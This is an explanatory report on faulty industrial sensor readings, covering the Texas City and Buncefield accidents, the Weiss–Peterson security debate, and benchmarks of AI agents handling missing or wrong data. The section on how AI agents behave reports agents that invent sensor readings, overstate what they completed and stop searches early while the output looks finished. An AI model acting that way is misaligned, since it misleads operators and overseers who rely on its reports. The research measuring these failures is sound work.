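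Errors can go undetected even without an attacker. If a technician calibrates all three meters against a reference that is 5 percent off, they read 105, 63 and 42 instead of 100, 60 and 40, and the readings still balance. So a small residual does not show that the readings are true, although a large one can show that something is wrong.

### Texas City and Buncefield

Two accidents in 2005 test these distinctions on real plants. Neither involved an attack.

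On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower while restarting a unit. The escaping liquid formed a vapor cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the tower's level transmitter covered only the range from 4 to 9 feet. Shortly after 1 p.m., it indicated 7.9 feet, but the Board later calculated that the liquid was at about 158 feet.

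The instrument measured the liquid's level by the upward force on a metal cylinder hanging in it. Once the cylinder was fully submerged, that force depended only on the liquid's density, which fell as the operators heated the liquid. The indicated level therefore fell slowly while the real level rose. The calibration also used an outdated figure for the liquid's density. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

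The reading was authentic, timely and plausible, and it would have passed a test for stuck values because it kept moving, but it was inconsistent with the flows. Feed was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, and no liquid product left the tower for more than three hours. In that time some 2,500 barrels went in, while the five-foot band in a tower 12.5 feet across holds about 110. The control system had the data needed to reject the reading, but nobody had combined it. The investigators found that the system displayed the flows in and out on different screens and did not calculate the balance.

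In Control Global's *Engineering and network security*, Weiss cites the accident and points out that neither firewall logs nor network monitoring would have identified the false level reading. Authentication would not have helped either, since it would have confirmed that the false reading came from the right instrument.

At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, the fault was a stuck value. On the night of December 10, a pipeline began filling Tank 912 with gasoline. According to *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), a report by the British authorities responsible for major hazards, the tank's gauge stopped moving at about 3 a.m., when the tank was roughly two-thirds full. Fuel kept arriving at about 550 cubic meters an hour. By 5:20, when the tank began to overflow, almost 1,300 cubic meters more had gone in without changing the displayed level. The vapor exploded at about 6 a.m.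 and injured more than 40 people.

A range check would have accepted the stuck gauge's reading, because two-thirds full is an ordinary level for a tank. Comparing the level with the incoming flow would have exposed the fault within minutes, but the control room staff had limited information about what the pipeline was delivering. The tank's ordinary high-level alarms could not catch the fault because they took their level from the same gauge. A switch at the top of the tank, independent of the gauge, was meant to stop the filling, but it did not work because staff had never fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position.

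The same gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. A validation system that kept a record of each sensor's failures could have flagged it as unreliable before that night, but an agent that received only the latest level would have had no access to that history.

### Weiss's case for the raw signal

Weiss argues from accidents like these that security specialists protect the network and assume the readings entering it are correct, though nothing at level 0 justifies that assumption. He makes separate arguments about authentication and accuracy.

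Most sensors provide no proof of where a reading came from and cannot block unauthorized changes to their settings. In *IEEE paper on process sensor monitoring*, Weiss (2022) quotes an engineer in Abu Dhabi who could plug a handheld communicator into most instruments and change anything, because they had no passwords. The communicator uses HART, a protocol that adds digital messages to the wires of a 4–20 mA loop. Technicians can now run the same software on a phone and connect to the sensor by Bluetooth, as Control Global described in 2022, so a device that goes online can reach the settings of an otherwise isolated sensor.

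Operator screens also omit evidence of a sensor's condition. Small fluctuations lasting from milliseconds to seconds can reveal a plugged connecting pipe, a loose part or a vibrating pump, but filtering and slow sampling remove them before a reading reaches a screen or historian. Weiss wants plants to record the electric current directly from the sensor's wires, before the PLC converts it, and to analyze it on a separate network. In one of his examples, a power-plant turbine would not restart and its screens showed nothing wrong, but engineers found a bad temperature sensor by examining the unfiltered signals.

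Ramuhalli and colleagues note that a blocked or leaking sensing line can slow a sensor's response, and a slow response is easier to see in a rapidly sampled signal than in hourly averages. A recording taken at the sensor's wires would also expose an error introduced later by a wrong conversion or by someone who had taken over the PLC.

But the raw signal shows only what the sensor sent, so Weiss goes too far in calling it "ground truth". If the spare sensor on the tank sends 12 milliamps, a monitor on its wires records 12 milliamps, and only someone who knows the sensor's range can tell that the level is 62 percent and not 50. At Texas City, the raw signal would have fallen along with the reading on the screen. Recording the current lets a plant check everything after the sensor, but to check the sensor itself, the plant still needs to interpret the signal or compare it with something else.

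The main evidence for the approach is a case study that Weiss and colleagues published in the magazine *IEEE Computer* in November 2022. That February, a team recorded the raw signals on one line of a manufacturing plant and analyzed them with machine learning. Weiss (2023), in *IoT, IIoT, and supply chain implications*, a presentation to a US federal advisory board, says there were 16 sensors, measuring pressure, temperature, flow, motor current, vibration and valve position. More than half were inoperable or out of calibration, but the operator screens showed no fault. The team also found problems with the feed pumps. It estimated the total loss at about 3 percent of the plant's net productivity, which Weiss says could be tens of millions of dollars a year at a large site.

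The result is striking, but the sample is small, with at least nine of 16 sensors affected, all on one line. The fullest account, in Control Global, says that these sensors were inoperable or out of specification "during some of the identified events", so they may have worked at other times. The 3 percent includes the pump problems, so it does not measure the effect of bad readings alone.

The accounts also conflict on how the team came to study this plant. The 2022 account states that the facility had no reason to suspect the line, but according to the 2023 presentation, its managers already felt that the sensors and screens did not reflect actual productivity. Control Global's *The unaddressed cyber frontier* (2025) describes a project to diagnose "chronic reliability issues". If the later accounts are right, the plant was more likely than most to have bad sensors. The contrast with nuclear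 plants, where over 90 percent of sensors stay within specification, may reflect both how this plant was chosen and the nuclear industry's regular calibration. The study shows that a plant can run for some time on many faulty sensors without its staff noticing, but not how common this is.

Weiss also has a commercial connection to the subject. He runs a consulting firm for control-system security, and until April 2019 he supported Siga, a company that sells monitoring of raw signals.

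### Peterson's reply

The best-known critic of this position is Dale Peterson, a security consultant who runs the S4 conference on industrial security. He does not dispute that level 0 devices lack authentication. In a poll he ran, 97 percent of the industrial security audience already knew this, according to Control Global's *Lack of authentication of process sensors does not appear to bother people* (2021). In *Two Real Questions on the Weissian Crusade for Securing Process Sensors* (2018), Peterson asked what risk plants were accepting and how much a remedy would reduce it for the money.

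Peterson (2021), in *Properly Prioritizing Level 0 and Level 1 Security*, argues for securing controllers before sensors. He reasons that an attacker who takes over one sensor can falsify one reading, while an attacker who takes over the PLC can falsify the readings of every sensor connected to it, send commands to every valve and change the control logic. A secure PLC can also protect the devices behind it, and authenticating sensors would require a PLC that supports it. He would delay new security measures for older sensors, even those with a network address, for at least five years.

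The argument also depends on access, since most attacks come from the business network and reach the PLC before they reach a wired sensor. Somebody standing beside the sensor can usually do more damage by unplugging a cable or smashing something. Peterson (2022), in *Let's Talk Level 0 and Risk Management*, adds that an attacker at the wires could feed the same false signal to both the PLC and a separate monitoring network, so the two would agree. Building that second network is expensive, and someone has to match its values to those in the control system and keep the matches up to date.

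Where false readings are an unacceptable risk, Peterson recommends comparing each reported value with the state of the rest of the process. His example is Digital Ghost, a GE system that used a simulated turbine trained on operating data. The system identified sensor values that were inconsistent with the others, calculated what they should have been, and passed the corrected values to the control system. It works the same way whether the cause is a broken sensor or an attack. This is the residual method from the pipe example, applied on a larger scale.

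Peterson's ranking is persuasive for a plant with a limited budget and a PLC that accepts commands from anyone. Weiss's strongest answer is that a calibration tool on an infected phone could change a sensor's settings without an attacker coming near the sensor. He offers less evidence on how often attackers have done this.

The result of Liu, Ning and Reiter shows how Peterson's preferred check can fail. If all three meters in the pipe example connect to one PLC, an attacker who controls it can choose errors of the form Hc, which comparing the reported values will not detect. Peterson would reply that the plant should have secured the PLC. Until it does, a reading that reaches the monitoring software by another path is more useful than another reading through the same controller.

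How many sensors need such a path is an open question. Peterson has suggested that 5 percent or fewer might be enough if someone could work out which ones, and Siga's Ilan Gendelman told him that 7 to 10 percent gives a representative sample. Weiss rejected sampling, pointing out that the team at the manufacturing plant monitored every sensor on the line and the plant's staff then found at least two more with calibration problems elsewhere. The algebra gives some support to both views. A plant would have to protect two of the three meters, far more than 10 percent, to rule out every hidden error in the three pipes, but it might need to protect only the meter on one branch if the concern is that the flow there could cause an explosion.

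### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*ICS Cybersecurity Recommendations for Level 0 and Level 1 Devices* (2021), from the water industry security body WaterISAC, already described the disagreement as one about priority. Since then the two positions have moved somewhat closer. In November 2025, Weiss acknowledged in Control Global that security had improved at levels 1 and 2, which include the controllers that Peterson would secure before any sensor, but said that sensors had not kept pace. In June 2026, Weiss and Darrell Eilts, the chief information officer of the New Orleans water utility, published another article in *IEEE Computer*, calling for engineers and network specialists to work together. Control Global's summary emphasizes limiting the physical consequences of a failure, whatever its cause. Peterson's 2022 list of priorities also includes "eliminating high consequence events".

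They still disagree on what counts as a cyber incident. In their May 2026 article *Key Differences Between Network Cybersecurity and Control System Cybersecurity*, Weiss and Weissberger count more than 20 million control-system cyber incidents and more than 30,000 deaths. The article doesn't break down these totals, which include accidents with no malicious cause. The totals may indicate how much harm control system failures cause in general, but they don't help a plant estimate how likely an attack on its sensors is.

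Recent attacks fit Peterson's order of priorities better. YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026) reports findings, released on November 30 by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, that a group called CyberAv3ngers tampered with safety logic in controllers and weakened alarms. The attackers did not need to falsify a sensor at its wires. Still, a separate recording of the sensor signals could have shown operators a dangerous level after its alarm had stopped working, which gives some support to Weiss.

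Peterson and Weiss have partly been answering different questions. In October 2022, Peterson asked whether sensors produce accurate data and whether their lack of authentication deserves priority within one to three years. Weiss quotes him as answering "I have no idea" to the first question, and he answered no to the second. Accuracy is the more pressing question for a plant about to connect an agent, because the agent will use a drifting sensor's readings even if there is never an attack.

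Peterson gives low priority to controllers that only collect readings, partly because there are several ways to detect bad data. That made sense when the readings fed a chart that an engineer looked at once a week. The reasoning is weaker if an agent orders parts or schedules a shutdown based on those readings, because the plant then has to apply the checks that it could previously leave to the engineer. Lee's case for establishing visibility before adopting AI does not cover these checks.

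## How AI agents behave when readings are missing or wrong

An engineer who sees a tank's level reading stay at 62 percent in the middle of a large batch may suspect the sensor. An agent that takes over the engineer's work also needs a way to question the reading, or someone has to build checks around the agent. Agents can fail in four ways when readings are missing or wrong, and each needs a different remedy.

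| Failure | What it would look like on the tank |
|---|---|
| Accepting a false reading | The sensor sticks at 62 percent while the level climbs to 80, and the agent plans with 62 |
| Inventing a missing reading | The historian has nothing after 9:10, and the agent reports 58 percent for 10:00 |
| Miscopying a correct reading | The historian returns 37 percent, and the agent writes 73 in its order |
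| Treating silence as normality | The alarm link is down, and the agent reports that the tank has had no alarms |

Better sensors would mainly prevent the first failure, because the other three can happen even when every instrument works properly. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, recorded data and written questions, so how well it applies to a running plant varies from case to case.

### Accepting a false reading

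In one of the clearest tests, *DURA-CPS* (Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues, 2025) put a language model in charge of a simulated car at a four-way intersection without traffic signals. The model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, had 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. It received camera images and text summaries of what the car's laser scanner and radar had detected, and chose maneuvers such as waiting or accelerating.

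In one scenario, the team added a nonexistent obstacle to the object data. The camera images showed nothing there, but the model consistently treated the obstacle as real and often braked hard. A separate safety monitor, which used geometry to check each proposed maneuver, flagged at least one maneuver as unsafe in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 1 of 15 in the same light traffic without the false obstacle. In another scenario, the team made a real oncoming car seem more aggressive than it was. The car the model controlled collided in 3 of 15 runs, compared with 1 of 15 in similar traffic with correct data, and got stuck waiting for a gap in 3 runs.

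The model had evidence against the false obstacle and did not use it. The same failure would be worrying in a plant, where the flow into a tank may likewise contradict its level reading. But Srinivasan and colleagues chose a relatively weak planner to expose failures, and later models may be better at comparing an image with a text summary. Braking was also not obviously wrong. A driver who can't tell whether an obstacle is real has good reason to slow down, although not so sharply as to be hit from behind. Plants face the same difficulty, because closing a tank's inlet after a high reading guards against an overflow but may leave the next batch short if the reading was false.

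Conventional software accepts false readings too, as the PLC does when the tank's sensor sticks. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared AI and conventional software on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it in a marked zone. Meta's Llama 3 planned the movements in one set of runs and a fixed script planned them in the other, with the same starting positions and faults. The faults were outdated position data, a slipping grip, targets beyond the arm's reach, and a combination of the first two. Of 60 runs each, both planners succeeded in the same 33.

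This suggests that much of the harm from such faults has nothing to do with language models. The evidence is weaker for outdated readings. Joy intended to test delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so the block was never more than 2.5 centimeters from its reported position, which the gripper could tolerate. A tank level that is 50 minutes old is a much larger error relative to the decision that depends on it.

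### Whether a model knows which reading to doubt

To question a reading, an agent needs to know what other instruments should show. For example, vibration should rise if a pump's bearing is failing, so a steady vibration reading would be suspicious. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests this knowledge with multiple-choice questions generated from tables in international standards, which link the faults of ten types of machine to the measurements that reveal them. Of the 8,296 questions, 2,667 have a single correct answer. An example in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) asks which of five measurements is most relevant to a fault in an electric motor's rotor windings. The answer is electric current, and one of the wrong options is debris in the oil.

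OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 60.4 percent, about the same as the 60.2 percent average of three human experts who answered a selection of the questions. The researchers then reordered and relabeled the options and had another model reword the questions, keeping the facts the same. After these changes, o1 fell to 44.2 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell from 54.0 to 24.1, so part of the original scores must have depended on wording and layout. The share of questions on which o1 chose a wrong option along with the right one also rose, from 11.2 to 23.6 percent. A maintenance agent that made this error would send technicians to inspect healthy parts.

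OpenAI has since replaced o1 several times. Damarla and Zhu published newer scores in July 2026, but these come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old open model, so they do not show how o1's successors would do. Training Qwen2.5-7B on four-fifths of the questions raised its accuracy on the remaining 534 from 55.4 to 88.0 percent. Yet it answered only 39.5 percent of questions correctly in both their original and reworded forms.

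Even the 88 percent probably overstates what the model learned. The questions come from a limited set of templates and were split randomly between training and test sets, so many test questions are likely to closely resemble training questions. A search program that used no generative model and only looked for similar training questions scored 73.4 percent.

These questions are also easier than the problem an agent faces in a plant, because each one names the machine and the fault or sensor and includes the answer among a few options. An agent monitoring a tank has to notice that something is wrong without being asked. A model that fails the written questions would probably struggle in a plant too, but it may pass them and still accept a stuck reading because nothing in its task tells it to check.

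### Inventing a missing reading

The best-documented test of agents on real industrial records is IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of 141 tasks about four chillers, which produce cold water for cooling, and two air-handling units at a data center. The agents could query more than 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 maintenance orders covering 11 years. The researchers deliberately left gaps and flat stretches in the sensor data.

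Task 507 asks for Chiller 9's predicted energy use in the week of April 27, 2020. The power sensor reads 0.0 from April 20 to 25 because the chiller was not running, so the correct response is to say that the data are insufficient for a forecast. Task 511 sounds similar, but it asks for a forecast for the following week based on data from the week of April 27, and the agent has to provide one. An agent that always forecasts or always declines will therefore fail one of the two tasks.

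Patel and colleagues do not report how each model did on task 507. Across all the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 65 percent, the most of seven models, when a supervising agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last. When the system had to write a complete plan before retrieving anything, GPT-4.1's score fell to 38 percent and no model exceeded 46 percent. One likely reason is that a plan written in advance has no step for handling an unexpected week of zeros.

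The researchers also looked for recurring problems in 881 recorded runs. Besides the failures in an existing classification, their software found 122 cases (at most 14 percent of the runs) in which an agent overstated what it had completed, and 160 in which it did not recover properly from an error. Like an invented reading, an overstatement can leave the user with an answer that looks finished but lacks the data to support it, though not all 122 cases were invented readings.

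*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) examines the benchmark's failures and lists "fabricated sensor readings", made-up equipment identifiers and miscounted events among them. This is direct evidence that agents invented readings on these tasks, but the paper gives no counts, so how often they did so is unknown.

They attribute this to the agents having to do too much with loosely organized documents. To answer a question about one chiller, a model had to find the right files, match names across them, count records and interpret the result. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru moved the data into a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the links between them, such as which sensor belongs to which chiller. The model then only had to write a query, and the database did the searching and counting. If the model makes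 up a chiller, a query for it should return nothing instead of a plausible number.

With this arrangement, GPT-4 passed 82 percent of 139 tasks, compared with 65 percent before. Under the benchmark's original scoring rules, GPT-4.1 rose from 65 to 71 percent on completing tasks but fell from 77 to 51 percent on retrieving the right data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute the fall to forecasting tasks, which a database query cannot perform. A different AI model also judged the results, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Both researchers work for the company behind the graph database they tested, which is another reason to wait for an independent result.

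A simpler remedy is to let the agent ask questions. In the IBM analysis, agents failed to ask for clarification in about 10 percent of cases. When the team then let the specialized agents question their supervising agent at any point, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59 to 66 percent. In a plant, the person or program that receives the question needs to know the answer, and nobody could have told an agent what the stray temperature sensor TX-17 measures.

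Results also vary widely by type of equipment. The agents were nearly perfect on 42 further tasks drawn from a maintenance system in production use, but they completed four of 15 tasks (26.7 percent) about compressor faults in metro trains. The production tasks are the closest of these tests to a live plant, but they are based on maintenance orders, which pose a different problem from a stream of raw readings. GPT-4.1 and the other models have also been superseded, so the scores are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to what a current agent can do.

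### Miscopying a correct reading

An agent can retrieve the right value and still use the wrong one. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) describes an agent that correctly found a vibration reading of 1.61 for machine M006, taken at 12:30 on August 19, 2025, but recorded it as 2.46 when it handled the same data later in the task. No check on the sensor would have caught this error, because the sensor and the stored value were both fine. If the plant's limit for that machine were 2.0, the agent would have sent a healthy machine for repair.

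This is one example, and Zeng and colleagues do not say how often such errors occurred. They measured how an agent's success on whole tasks changes with the amount of material it has to read. They varied the size of the files and databases for 15 office and data tasks from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) and kept the instructions the same.

| Material to read (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
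|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% | 72.0% |
| 64,000 | 65.3% | 52.0% |
| 128,000 | 34.0% | 38.7% |
| 256,000 | 14.7% | 21.3% |

The scores fell for several reasons, including forgotten instructions and searches that stopped too early. At the largest size, the material also exceeded Claude's limit of 200,000 tokens. Both models were among the strongest available when the results appeared in February 2026. Newer models have replaced them and may handle long material better, but the sizes in the test are ordinary for a plant. A sensor that reports every 15 minutes produces 2,880 readings in a 30-day month. If each reading's time, label and value take 20 tokens in total, one sensor's readings for the month take 57,600 tokens, close to the size at which GPT-5.2 failed almost half its tasks.

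Agents did better when they could write a short program that called the tools and returned only the final result. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7 to 49.3 percent, and Anthropic's version of the method raised Claude's from 34.0 to 49.3 percent. The method keeps most of the readings out of the model's text. For example, a program can average the historian's data without retyping the numbers.

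Miscopying is probably the easiest of the four failures to prevent, because a correct record exists to compare with and no better model is needed. When the planning agent prepares an order based on the tank's level, it could supply only the label LT-101 and the time, and ordinary software could fetch the value and insert it. If an agent writes numbers itself, a program can compare each one with the historian before anyone acts on it.

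### Treating silence as normality

In another LOCA-bench task, an agent had to list all the products in an online shop that met certain criteria. The shop had more than 200 products, and the tool returned them in pages of 100. The agent read the first page, found no matches and stopped, leaving the output file empty. A complete search with no matches would have left the same empty file, so nobody could tell from the file that the agent had stopped early. An agent could make the same mistake if it asked a historian for the night's alarms and read only the first page of the reply.

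The risk seems to grow with the amount of data. Zeng and colleagues found that the agents made more tool calls as the material grew, but that the number of calls leveled off once the material reached about 96,000 tokens. Beyond that, the agents left a growing share of the material unread.

Missing data can also be normal. A historian that stores only changes may record nothing for an hour because a tank's level is steady. If the gateway has lost its connection, however, the level during that hour is unknown. A zero reading is also ambiguous. Chiller 9's power sensor showed 0.0 because the chiller was off, but a failed sensor on a running chiller might show the same value. An agent could tell the two cases apart by checking the chiller's run status, load and condenser water flow, which are all in the benchmark's data. If the power reads zero while the other data show the chiller running at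 70 percent load, the power reading is almost certainly wrong.

Yet AssetOpsBench seldom requires that comparison. Patel and colleagues explain that the gaps and flat stretches in the data come mainly from machines that were idle or in seasonal use, and to a lesser extent from faulty sensors. The tasks therefore test whether an agent recognizes an idle machine more than whether it recognizes a broken instrument. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru call the data "clean", which does not fit that description. They are right, though, that many plants have worse data, and they mention sensors that drift or stick at zero as typical of real sites. A good score on this benchmark would be weak evidence that an agent can recognize a stuck level sensor.

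### An agent that compensated for a faulty sensor

A language model can also reduce the harm from a bad reading. In *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a small underwater vehicle that worked out its position from GPS and a Doppler velocity log, which uses sound to measure the vehicle's speed. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, weighted each instrument by the expected size of its errors.

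After 30 seconds, the team gave the velocity log a constant false sideways speed of 0.8 meters per second. With fixed weights, the filter kept giving the log the same weight, and the peak sideways error in the estimated position was about 3.3 meters. In the other version, once the fault had been detected, a language model multiplied the filter's expected error variance for the velocity log by 20 and halved it for GPS. The peak error fell by 76 percent, to about 0.8 meters.

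A simpler case shows how strong this adjustment is. Suppose two level sensors on the tank have equal error variances, R₁ and R₂, and software averages them in proportion to 1/R. The weight of the first is:

w₁ = (1/R₁) ÷ (1/R₁ + 1/R₂) = 50 percent

If R₁ becomes 20 times larger and R₂ half as large, the weight becomes:

w₁ = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 2) = 2.4 percent

The suspect sensor still contributes to the average but hardly affects it. If the suspect sensor read 62 percent and the other read 37, the average would move from 49.5 to 37.6 percent.

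The model chose this response even though nobody had programmed a rule for that fault, which is a point in favor of using a model. But the comparison was with a filter whose weights were fixed. Engineers have long had filters that adjust their weights by formula when an instrument starts to disagree with the others, and a fair test would include one. The fault was also simulated, and the team's trials with a real vehicle in a lake involved a missing rudder, not a bad sensor. The remedy worked because GPS was still reliable, whereas a tank with a single level sensor has no second instrument to favor.

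The experiment shows more about responding to a fault than about finding one. In the vehicle's general design, the software calls the language model only after a fixed threshold is crossed, for example when the vehicle strays too far from its planned route for several readings in a row. There is little data on how often a model would notice an unannounced sensor fault by itself. Conventional rules can do some of this detection. In the knowledge-graph study, a version with no language model passed all 120 tasks that involved monitoring rules and anomaly detection, although its developers had written the software with the benchmark in mind. A plant could reasonably use rules and residuals to detect the fault and a model to interpret it.

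### Telemetry designed for agents

Several of these failures are harder to avoid because the agent receives only a number, or nothing at all, with no indication of what that means. Some researchers propose changing the data instead of the model, by adding information about provenance (where a value came from), uncertainty (how far it could be from the truth) and coverage (whether anything is missing).

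Mandarapu and Kunkunuru use a simple form of provenance. If their graph lacks a fact, such as how a type of pump usually fails, a language model adds it with the label "LLM-derived", so later users can distinguish it from what the plant recorded. Answers produced this way met the benchmark's criteria on 72 of 88 questions about equipment the graph had not covered. The method suits general knowledge about pumps. It would be dangerous for a reading such as the tank's level at 10:00, because general knowledge cannot supply it, and the label would give little protection if the next program ignored it.

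**Uncertainty.** A reading becomes less certain as it ages, and a plant can often put a number on this. Suppose the tank's sensor is accurate to within 2 percentage points, and the level can rise or fall by at most 1 point a minute. The last good reading was 62 percent at 9:10. After t minutes, the true level lies somewhere in the range:

62 ± (2 + t)

The next batch needs 25 cubic meters, which is 50 percent of the tank. The tank is certain to hold that much only while 62 − 2 − t is at least 50, so the agent can approve the batch until 9:20. By 10:00, the tank could be anywhere from 10 percent to 100 percent full, and the only sensible response is to get a new reading. An agent that received the range instead of the number 62 could reach that conclusion without knowing anything about gateways or status codes. The calculation assumes the reading was accurate at 9:10, so it does not cover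 a stuck sensor.

**Coverage.** The most developed proposal comes from He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, published in August 2026. They designed a way of recording events for agents that run cloud software, so that an agent can tell "no alarm" from "no data". For the tank's alarms, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The gateway groups its records into numbered batches and signs each batch with a secret key.
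2. Each batch includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a deleted or altered batch breaks the chain.
3. A collector checks the signature, fingerprint and numbering before it stores a batch. It also keeps a separate note of the latest batch number, in case someone deletes the end of the chain.
4. When an agent asks about a period, a program checks the chain for that period and attaches one of four labels to the answer: complete, truncated, tampered or gap.

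Suppose an agent checks whether the tank had a high-level alarm between 9:00 and 10:00. A result of "none, complete" means that the collector received everything the gateway recorded in that hour. "None, gap" means that some batches are missing and could have contained an alarm. An ordinary log would return an empty list in both cases.

In tests on two sets of cloud services, the system detected all 500 alterations that He and Yu made to stored records. It also reduced the text an agent had to read by 88.8 percent, which might reduce the errors agents make when reading long material. The design keeps free text separate from the structured records, and none of the 50 prompt injection attempts against each version tested succeeded. These are good results, but nobody has shown that the approach works with industrial protocols or with gateways that have little spare computing power.

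The guarantee of completeness is also limited. He and Yu state that their system cannot show that nothing happened where no instrument was recording. The system relies on the device that signs the records, and since a 4–20 mA sensor cannot sign records, the signature would cover only the path from the gateway onward. The gateway that lost its connection at 9:10 could have signed and numbered every outdated reading of 62 it supplied afterward, and the agent would have received a complete, untampered series. To prevent that, each record would also need the status code that the copying script dropped, or the time the PLC last responded.

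The labels help only if they affect what the agent does. An agent that reads "gap" may still report that there were no alarms, just as the simulated driver braked for an obstacle that its camera did not show. When coverage is incomplete, the query tool can prevent such a report by replacing the empty list with a message that the alarm history for that hour is unavailable.

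## Acting on wrong readings in just-in-time production

A wrong count of parts does harm only when a person, a fixed rule or an agent uses it to decide whether to order more. Just-in-time plants make that decision many times a day and keep little stock to cover a bad one.

### From a card to an automatic order

Suppose a worker on an assembly line fits one steel bracket to each product, 60 an hour, and the brackets come in bins of 60 from a store elsewhere on the site. In the classic system, the worker orders another bin by sending back the card from the last one. The card carries almost no information, but when it goes back depends on the physical parts. If the worker throws away a bent bracket, the bin empties and the next card goes back a minute sooner, so the losses never build up. A lost card is more serious, because the store then receives no order.

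Many plants have replaced the card with a bin sensor, often a scale that divides the weight of the parts by the weight of one. If a bracket weighs 200 grams, 12 kilograms means 60 brackets. Other plants calculate the count with software that adds each delivery to a stored number and subtracts one bracket for each finished product. This saves the cost of a sensor, but the count will still include the bent bracket unless somebody records the loss.

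Ordering software then applies a rule to the count. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, analyze a common one, which orders a fixed quantity whenever the parts on hand and on order together fall to a reorder point:

reorder point = expected use during delivery + safety stock

An agent can take over this step. *Flowr* (2026) describes a supermarket agent that retrieves live stock levels through MCP, compares them with sales forecasts and preset thresholds, and issues signals that start purchasing. The agent refers unusual cases to people.

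### How long the line stands idle

Let R be the reorder point, d the number of parts the line uses per minute, L the delivery time in minutes, and b the overcount, meaning the number of parts in the count that are not in the bin. When the count falls to R, the software places an order, but the bin holds only R − b parts. They last (R − b)/d minutes. If the delivery takes longer than that, the line stands idle for the difference:

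idle time = max(0, L − (R − b)/d)

The "max" sets the idle time to zero when the parts outlast the delivery.

The bracket line uses 60 parts an hour, or one a minute. Suppose it reorders at 60 and a delivery takes 45 minutes, so the safety stock is 15. Somebody then replaces the plastic bin on the scale with a steel one that weighs 4 kilograms more. The scale still works, but it now reports 20 brackets too many. When it shows 60, the bin holds 40:

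max(0, 45 − (60 − 20)/1) = 5 minutes

The scale stays wrong, so the line stops for 5 minutes before every delivery. If each delivery brings 60 brackets, the line loses 5 minutes in every 65, or nearly 8 percent of its output.

| Overcount | Brackets really in the bin at reorder | Idle time per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | None |
| 10 | 50 | None |
| 15 | 45 | None |
| 20 | 40 | 5 minutes |
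| 30 | 30 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 0 | 45 minutes |

Safety stock covers the first 15 missing brackets, and each one after that delays production by a minute. If the count is more than 60 too high, the bin empties before the count reaches the reorder point, so no order goes out.

### One bent bracket an hour

A calculated count can start out correct and become dangerous slowly. Suppose the worker throws away one bent bracket an hour and nobody records it. Kang and Gershwin derived an approximate formula for the first shortage, in which s is the rate of unrecorded loss and Q is the size of each order. With the times in hours, it gives:

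first shortage ≈ (R − dL)/s + Q/(d + s) = (60 − 45)/1 + 60/61 = 15.98 hours

The losses use up the safety stock in 15 hours. In the sixteenth hour, the line needs 61 brackets, 60 for products and one to replace another bent bracket, but the delivery contains only 60. The line therefore stops about a minute before the end of the second eight-hour shift.

A one-minute stop is easy to ignore, but if nobody corrects the count, each stop lasts about a minute longer than the last. After roughly 77 hours, the bin is empty while the count is still just over 60 brackets. The stopped line uses no brackets, so the count doesn't change and the software never orders again. Kang and Gershwin call this a replenishment freeze. Factory workers would probably notice long before then because they would be standing at a stopped line, whereas an empty shelf in a shop can go unnoticed for days.

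More stock would delay the problem and conceal it. If the plant reordered at 480 brackets, enough for a whole shift, the same loss would take about 436 hours to stop the line, or nearly 11 weeks of single-shift work. A monthly stock count would correct the record before then, so production would not be interrupted, but nobody would have an urgent reason to ask why the brackets were bent. With 60 in reserve, the fault shows up within two shifts. This early exposure is the intended benefit of just-in-time production, but it gives the plant only those two shifts to find the fault.

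More time to respond also helps only if it is used. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) modeled an electronics plant that could not buy chips in periods 3 to 6 of a ten-period run. Three conventional planning programs, none of them an AI agent, each delivered 24 of 40 monitors on time when they learned of the block as it began. With notice in period 1, two of them bought ahead and delivered all 40. The third delivered only 28, but would have delivered all 40 if storage had been cheaper.

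### When the count is too low

An undercount leads to excess stock. If the scale reads 20 brackets too low, the software orders when the bin holds 80, and 35 are left instead of 15 when the delivery arrives. The line keeps running, but the extra brackets tie up a little money and space.

A scale stuck at a low value is worse. Suppose it always shows 40. The software orders 60, and when they arrive the reading is still below the reorder point, so it orders 60 more. Deliveries now come every 45 minutes, which is 80 brackets an hour for a line that uses 60. The surplus grows by 20 an hour, or 160 in a shift. If the sensor stuck just after a delivery, a rack that holds 100 brackets would overflow in an hour and a half, and the extra bins would end up in the aisles. If other lines use the same brackets, this surplus may leave them short.

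### How often stock records are wrong

The best-known measurements of stock record errors come from shops. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records in 37 stores of one retailer and found 65 percent of them inaccurate. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4 percent of the variation in the size of the errors, and differences between stores for only 2.7 percent, so a manager looking for bad records would do better to start with certain product categories than with certain stores. At another large retailer, Kang and Gershwin found that only 51 percent of records in an average store matched the shelves exactly and 76 percent were within five items of the actual stock.

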